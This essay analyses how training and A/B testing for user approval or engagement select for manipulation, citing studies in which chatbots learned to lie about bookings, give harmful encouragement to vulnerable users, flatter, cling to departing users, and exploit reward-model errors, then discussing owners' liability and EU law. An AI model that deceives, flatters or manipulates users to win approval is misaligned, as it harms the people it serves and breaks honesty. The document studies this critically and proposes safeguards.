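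Selection is clearly the best explanation here, because the original model rarely behaved this way in most of the settings and nobody instructed it to start. But the researchers set up the simulated users to reward harmful answers, and they acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training will do if some users respond like this, but it doesn't measure how many real users do.

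In another version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and still gave the others appropriate advice. A company running an ordinary A/B test of one fixed message would probably have rejected the tactic. Suppose harmful encouragement raises approval from 40% to 90% among the vulnerable 2%, but lowers it from 60% to 10% among everyone else. Using it on everybody would cut average approval from 59.6% to 11.6%. Using it only on the vulnerable users would raise the average to 60.6%, and a company looking at that average would see no sign of harm.

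Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the data, the booking assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead of lying about bookings. The filter had changed which tactics were rewarded, but users still disliked hearing about errors.

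Williams and colleagues also had some models write out their reasoning before answering. The models nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A sincere-sounding explanation doesn't necessarily show why the tactic was rewarded. The same is true of the employee who reads a retention script and believes it is there to find faults. Written reasoning also may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

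### Competing for simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to win customers, voters and social-media users. The title is their name for the trade-off they found, in which models compete more successfully but behave worse. Each model had about eight billion weights. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and posts about news articles. The prompts told them to stay true to the source material.

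For each task, a model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then played 20 characters in turn and chose between the messages as each one. In the simpler method, the researchers fine-tuned the first model on the message that most characters preferred. In the other, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the characters thought of both messages. The researchers then tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per task.

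In this table, "gain" is the trained model's win rate against its original version, minus 50%. The other columns show how often a checking model found a problem before and after training:

| Model and method | Sales gain | Misrepresentation | Election gain | Disinformation | Social-media gain | Disinformation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, winners only | 0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% | 2.41 | 5.70% → 6.97% | 5.44 | 1.66% → 3.97% |
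| Qwen, text feedback | 0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% | 3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% | 7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Llama, winners only | 6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% | 4.16 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 2.82 | 7.78% → 6.64% |
| Llama, text feedback | 5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% | 4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Most problems became more common, but disinformation in Llama's social-media posts fell. Populist language in campaign statements rose for both models, for example from 26.7% to 30.0% for Qwen trained on winners only.

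For sales and elections, the abstract combines gains and harms from different trained models, which makes the tradeoff look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained on winners only, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% comes from Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's largest gain with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The social-media figures all come from one trained model. The "increase in sales" is also a win rate of about 56% instead of 50%. Total sales couldn't rise, because each simulated customer had to buy one of two products.

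Some changes are very small. Llama's misrepresentation rate with text feedback rose from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. The researchers ran the check three times on each set of pitches, and in two of the three runs the rates before and after training were identical. The rise in Qwen's social-media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much more convincing. However, the check for disinformation flags any number that isn't in the source, including true figures the model remembered as well as invented death tolls, and it misses false claims without numbers.

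El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Misrepresentation and populism again rose on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly less common.

They also tested the sales pitches on people. In 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), participants said the pitch from Llama with text feedback would make them more likely to buy. This is good evidence that the training made the pitches more appealing to people as well as to GPT-4o mini. But the statistical test treats the choices as independent when they came from only 38 people judging 49 pairs of pitches, so it overstates how certain the result is.

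Deception can't account for most of Llama's success unless the check missed a great deal of it. The share of misleading pitches rose by 0.32 percentage points, so even if each additional one turned a certain loss into a win, they would explain only about 0.3 of the 5.9 points that Llama gained. Misrepresentation may have increased because it often goes with confident, specific writing, which customers prefer. A pitch that accurately mentions soft silicone may appeal for the same reason as one that falsely claims it. In Qwen's social-media posts, disinformation could account for up to 3.1 of the 7.5 points gained, so selection *for* false claims is more plausible there.

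Selection explains these changes better than instruction does, because the models were instructed to be accurate. Imitation also played a part, since the researchers fine-tuned each model to reproduce its own winning messages. This is closer to copying successful headlines than training with rewards usually is.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined apps that offer users an artificial friend or partner. They had GPT-4o chat with six of them and say goodbye after four exchanges, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation to keep the user there:

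| App | Manipulative replies |
| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Adding Flourish, a mental wellness app, lowered it to 31.2%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies made the user feel guilty, hinted at something worth staying for, or described the character physically holding the user back.

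To test the tactics, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 people to chat with a similar character for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. If the character replied with a polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. If it mentioned "one more thing" it wanted to say before they left, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Upworthy used the same curiosity gap in its headlines. Guilt-inducing and coercive replies also kept people longer, but the effect was smaller. Enjoyment didn't explain the effect of any of the tactics. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

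A company that chose replies by how many further messages they drew would therefore keep the hook. A company that measured cancellations might drop it, because in another of the experiments manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to stop using the app, especially if the character sounded needy or coercive.

This is good evidence that the tactics exist and work, but it doesn't show where they came from, because De Freitas and colleagues examined what the apps wrote, not how their makers trained or instructed them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that apps which make money from engagement have an incentive to use these tactics. That makes selection plausible, but the same incentive could lead a designer to write a guilt-inducing instruction on purpose. The contrast with Flourish fits both explanations.

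Imitation probably best explains some of the replies. Putting an action between asterisks, as when a character grabs the user's arm, is a convention of online role-play, and clinging lovers are common in fiction. Users also write many of the characters on these apps, so a character may cling because its author described it as possessive. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), which estimates how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users, found no dominant strategy at Character.AI, probably because the study combined many user-created characters. Selection could still affect which characters people meet, since on three of the apps De Freitas and colleagues picked from the popular characters on the screen. The developers could separate these causes by running the same model with no character description, before and after any training for engagement.

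The fixed parts of an app are easier to explain. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* describes an app called Cute AI that asks departing users to choose between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports that Replika places the companion's picture behind its subscription screens and that another app, Linky, sends dozens of mostly suggestive notifications a day. Developers had to build these features, so someone most likely told them to, though tests may have helped keep the features in place. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) notes that interfaces used characters to pressure people long before generative AI, so designers had many earlier examples to copy.

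### Engagement as the stated goal

Meta openly trains some of its chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a model that predicted which of two replies would be more engaging to paid annotators. Two other models predicted whether a user would write back within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and the team used those predictions to choose training examples. The team then ran a seven-day A/B test on each new version.

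Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in the number of people using the characters and 19.4% in how much each person used them.

The exception, version 12, shows how a test can correct training. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, an unusually large lead. Emoji use had also jumped. But in the A/B test the number of users hardly changed, and use per person fell by 2.9%. Training had exploited errors in the reward model instead of making the chatbot more appealing to users. The team reduced the emojis and began to treat very high reward scores as a warning. At OpenAI, by contrast, users in the test did like HH, so the test supported what training had done.

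Selection best explains the changes in Meta's characters, because the team chose engagement as the goal and left much of the method to training. It isn't clear whether the characters became more manipulative. Positive replies rose from about 45% to 60%, but cheerful replies aren't necessarily manipulative, and needless refusals also became less common. The team's main list of monitored qualities doesn't include flattery or emotional pressure. A model that predicts whether users will write back could favour a hook at the end of a conversation.

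A company can also select for return visits without changing a model's weights. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) did this with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. AI agents analysed Ash's conversations and wrote up to three new versions of its *system prompt*, its standing instructions. Clinical experts reviewed the new versions, and an A/B test then compared them with the current prompt for about 48 hours. The company adopted the version that brought the most users back the next day, unless that version made the chatbot less safe or more sycophantic. The next round started from the adopted version.

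Over eight rounds, the measured gains added up to a 29.4% increase in next-day return visits. After correcting for winners that had benefited from luck, the researchers estimated a gain of 13.2%. Only two rounds had a clear winner when considered individually, so some instructions may have been kept by chance.

In the fourth round, an instruction to keep replies short raised the share of sycophantic messages to 13.78%, compared with 2.72% under the current prompt. Its effect on return visits was acceptable, but it failed the sycophancy check. Nobody had asked for flattery, and a company that looked only at return visits might have adopted the instruction. The winning change in the next round, called "Honest over agreeable", raised return visits by 5.1%. Selecting for return visits evidently doesn't always favour flattery, at least among people looking for help with their mental health.

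Ash acts as it does because of its instructions, and selection helps to explain why it has those instructions. This case fits Millikan's theory unusually well, because each prompt is a modified copy of an earlier winner. Reviewers can also read every line of a prompt, but they may not foresee what a line will do, as the instruction to be brief shows.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that chatbots were sycophantic on average in all 30 decision tasks, but found no substantial trend towards more sycophancy over time. We would expect such a trend if approval steadily selected for flattery across the industry, but developers may be holding sycophancy back with checks like Ash's. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users complained that it was cold. That October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that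 the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

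## Who answers for a tactic that nobody planned

A company that discovers its winning variant works by flattering or misleading people has to decide whether to keep it. Suppose Ruth owns a recipe website with a subscription that is free for the first month and costs $8 a month after that. Software tests layouts of the sign-up page and installs whichever gets the most sign-ups. The winning layout puts the $8 charge just below the bottom of some phone screens, and many people sign up without seeing it. Nobody intended this, but when an employee works out why the layout won and tells Ruth, she keeps it.

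There is a simple argument that Ruth has now adopted the layout's purpose:

1. She could easily replace the layout.
2. She keeps it because it brings in sign-ups, and she knows that many of these come from people who missed the price.
3. Someone who keeps a thing for its results, knowing how it gets them, is using it in that way.
4. Hiding the price is therefore one of her methods, just as if she had designed the layout herself.

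Ruth's extra sign-ups depend on customers missing the price, so their mistake is her means of getting the money. This answers an objection she might make to step 3, that she foresees the mistake but doesn't want it. A baker who takes deliveries at dawn knows that the lorry will wake the neighbours, but waking them is no part of his plan, because he would get his flour even if everyone slept through the noise.

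She would have a better defence if the layout also loaded faster and she kept it for that reason. The employee could check by offering her an equally fast layout with the price beside the button. If she turned it down because it sold less, speed wasn't her reason. Step 1 also matters, since an owner who needs two days to rebuild the page hasn't adopted anything in the meantime.

### Three owners with the same layout

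Maria and Tom own similar websites, and their software has installed the same layout on both. Maria had checked the page on several common phones and asked a sample of new customers what they would pay after the first month, and nearly all of them knew. The sentence stating that price disappears only on one brand of phone, which hardly anyone in her sample used. Tom never opened the page on a phone, and when refund requests doubled, he told his staff to answer them faster.

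*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) describes the four levels of fault in the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Ruth acted with knowledge, and also with purpose if the argument above is right. Tom was reckless if he suspected that customers were confused and carried on. He was negligent if he never suspected it but a reasonable owner would have. Maria wasn't at fault.

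Tom adopted a policy of installing whatever wins, and he is responsible for the results that such a policy can be expected to have, even though he can't have adopted a purpose he didn't know about. What an owner can be expected to foresee changes over time. In 2005 an owner might honestly have been surprised that a test favoured a hidden price, but that is less likely after years of publicity about dark patterns. Owners now have to check more to be in Maria's position.

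Maria still has money from people who never meant to pay. She should return it, just as someone who receives a neighbour's parcel by mistake should hand it over. If she learns about the hidden sentence and leaves it there, she is as much to blame as Ruth.

In a large company, one employee may see the refund requests while another sees the layout, and neither understands what is happening. Gervais and Nay point out that courts convict corporations, which have no minds, partly by adding together what different people in them know. Without such a rule, a company could protect itself by discouraging its staff from talking to each other. But under the rule, a court can also treat a company as having understood something that no person in it did. At OpenAI, for example, the staff who discussed GPT-4o's flattery may not have been the people who approved its release.

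### Carelessness

Klenk would say that Tom manipulates his customers, even though he isn't trying to trick them. On Klenk's view, a person manipulates others if he disregards whether his influence reveals reasons to them, even if he isn't conscious of that disregard. Tom and Ruth both fit this description, but Maria doesn't, because she took the trouble to find out whether her customers knew the price. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* applies the same view to software that runs A/B tests and automatically installs the winner. Someone who switches it on caring only about sales may still be acting manipulatively if the winner is a dark pattern.

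Klenk first called this attitude carelessness. He explains in his Cardiff University post that he now prefers "indifference", because manipulators often plan carefully and are careless only about giving people reasons.

The obvious objection is that this view counts too much as manipulation. It includes a father who gets his small son into a coat by turning it into a race, because he isn't trying to show him why coats are useful. Klenk also discusses a politician who gives voters good arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election. He accepts that such people manipulate, but replies that manipulation isn't wrong by definition and that parents are often entitled to it. This keeps the view consistent, but it means that calling Tom a manipulator doesn't settle whether he did anything wrong. To blame him, we need a further reason, for example that his customers lost money through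 a mistake he could easily have prevented.

Klenk worries that his view could make all generative AI manipulative, which would not help anyone tell acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. He suggests comparing the influence someone chose with the one they would have chosen if they had wanted to reveal reasons. Someone who wanted customers to understand the recipe subscription would put the price beside the button, so the actual layout fails the comparison. An honest discount passes, because a shop that wanted to inform people would advertise it in much the same way. Maria's page also fails, because the comparison applies to the page and not its owner. It may be a good way to find manipulative designs, but we still have to ask how careful Maria and Tom were before deciding whether to blame them.

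### Deception without a decision

Lauren Willis, in *Deception by Design* (2020), argues that cases like Tom's are bound to become common. Businesses increasingly use algorithms to design their advertisements, websites and cancellation processes. When deceiving customers is profitable, she writes, an algorithm programmed only to increase profit "will inevitably engage in deception".

"Inevitably" is too strong for a program that chooses among five layouts that all show the price clearly. The word is more plausible for software that writes its own variants, because some of them will eventually mislead people. Even then, the algorithm's measure of profit has to leave out the later cost of annoyed customers, or that cost has to be small.

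Willis is more worried about proving deception in court. Most US laws against deceptive business practices don't require proof of intent, but lawyers often rely on emails or testimony that show a company meant to mislead people. Tom's company has no such emails. Lawyers can also run an experiment to see how many people a page deceives, but this works badly when software shows different people different pages. If a company has 2,000 versions of its page and an expert needs 200 people to test each one, the experiment would require 400,000 people, and they would have to resemble the customers who saw each version. Even then, the expert couldn't recreate the moment when the software predicted that a particular customer was most likely to say yes.

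### Intent in American and European law

American law on deception mainly concerns how a business practice affects people. According to Willis, the law prohibits statements, omissions and practices that deceive, or are likely to deceive, consumers who are acting reasonably. Legislators left intent out of most of these laws partly because it is hard to prove. Ruth, Tom and Maria could therefore all have broken the law, although Maria could argue that a page that misleads only the owners of one brand of phone isn't likely to deceive a reasonable customer.

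Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It took effect on 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

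The words "or the effect" were a late addition to the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from 2025, say that the ban includes systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system might learn manipulative techniques from many examples of them in its training data, or through reinforcement learning. The ban would cover a chatbot that learned to manipulate users from their thumbs-up ratings, if the harm was serious enough.

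A company could reply that a technique is only used "purposefully" if a person had that purpose. The Commission takes the word to cover techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, whether or not anybody means to cause harm. But its guidelines don't bind the courts, and they recommend reading the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, so a judge might agree with the company. Prosecuting the company for deceptive techniques may be safer, since the guidelines treat these as a separate category that doesn't depend on intent.

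*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023), which comments on an earlier draft of the Act, suggests how a system could have a purpose without a human mind. On the account it uses, a system aims for an outcome if it could have acted differently, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will produce it, and benefits from it. The recipe website's software may well aim for sign-ups in this sense, but it doesn't aim for customers to miss the price, because it can't recognise when they do. A purely behavioural test for purpose could therefore miss the kind of unplanned tactics that the words "or the effect" seem designed to cover.

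Companies have another possible defence. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ban doesn't apply if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken appropriate measures to prevent and reduce it. So a company can break the rule without intending to, but how careful it was still matters. Maria's checks would help her here, but Tom has no such measures to show. The meaning of "incidental" is less clear. If a chatbot misleads someone once by chance, that is surely incidental, but a habit that became common because training rewarded it seems hard to describe that way.

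The ban would probably not cover the recipe website anyway, because losing $8 a month is hardly significant harm and simple testing software may not count as AI. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists companion apps designed to be more engaging among the systems unlikely to cause significant harm, as long as they don't use manipulative or deceptive practices. Ordinary EU consumer law has a lower threshold. A commercial practice can break it if it is likely to mislead an average consumer into a purchase, without proof of serious harm. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the average consumer is a poor standard when an AI system tailors its messages to individuals.

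The EU is also planning a Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament's briefing *Digital Fairness Act* says that the Commission scheduled a proposal for the fourth quarter of 2026, covering dark patterns, addictive design and influencer marketing, among other things. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, also promised a proposal before the end of the year, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text. How the law treats unplanned tactics will depend largely on whether it defines dark patterns by designers' intent or by the designs' effects on people.

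### Where a remedy can act

The earliest way to prevent an unplanned tactic is to restrict which variants can be tested. A regulator or a company could require every layout to show the price beside the button. This is easy to check and would have stopped all three recipe websites, but such a rule works only against tricks that somebody has already thought of. Makers of AI systems can also restrict how customers use their systems. Freshfields, a law firm, reports that the Commission expects these makers to build in safeguards, ban prohibited uses in their contracts and provide for human oversight, as far as this is feasible and proportionate.

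Another approach is to change the metric. Willis proposes that businesses should program their algorithms to increase profit only as far as customers' beliefs remain accurate. Suppose one layout gets 3.9% of visitors to sign up, but 35% of those customers are wrong about the price. Another gets 3.3% to sign up, and 5% of them are wrong. If the software rejects any layout that leaves more than 10% of customers mistaken, it will select the second layout despite its lower sign-up rate.

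A website with enough visitors to test changes in its sign-up rate also has enough new customers to survey about what they believe. By the sample-size formula used for A/B tests, detecting a rise in sign-ups from 3.0% to 3.3% takes about 52,000 visitors per layout, of whom roughly 1,550 will sign up. Detecting a rise in mistaken customers from 10% to 15% takes about 580 answers per layout, so the survey is large enough even if only four in ten new customers reply. However, the software may find a layout whose customers know the price but not how hard it is to cancel, much as the booking assistant in the earlier training experiment switched tactics.

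A person can also review each winning version before the software installs it and ask why it won. Reviewers can catch tricks that no rule mentions, though a company with thousands of versions could check only a sample. The bigger problem is that a review tells owners how their tactics work. If the law punished only owners who knew this, Tom would be safer than Ruth, and a lawyer might advise him never to look. Review is therefore likely to work only if owners are also liable for failing to look, or for the effects of their tactics regardless of what they knew.

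Liability for results leaves the choice of method to the company, which usually knows its own website best. Willis suggests that courts should presume that a business caused its customers' false beliefs if it profited from them, unless the business can show another cause. Courts would then not have to work out which of 2,000 pages misled which customer. She also suggests a stricter rule, under which profiting from customers' confusion is unfair no matter what caused it.

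Penalties have to be large because consumer agencies are short of money and many customers never complain, which lowers the chance of a company being caught. If a hidden price earns a company an extra $500,000 and the chance of being caught is one in twenty, the penalty must exceed $10 million to make the tactic unprofitable on average. A company that only had to return the money would still come out ahead on average. Penalties that large would be harsh on somebody like Maria, so it makes sense to require refunds from everyone and reserve the heaviest fines for owners who knew or didn't look.

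Hurwitz (2020), in *Designing a Pattern, Darkly*, is more cautious. He argues that the worst dark patterns almost certainly break existing consumer law, so regulators should use that law before anyone writes broader rules, and otherwise let designers and the market improve their practices. Willis also wants to start from existing law, and thinks judges could adopt both of her suggestions without new legislation. She disagrees with Hurwitz mainly about whether existing law can still be enforced when software designs the pages. Her presumption would also give owners a reason to investigate. Maria could use her customer survey to defend herself, whereas a law that punished only knowledge would make it safer for her not to run one.
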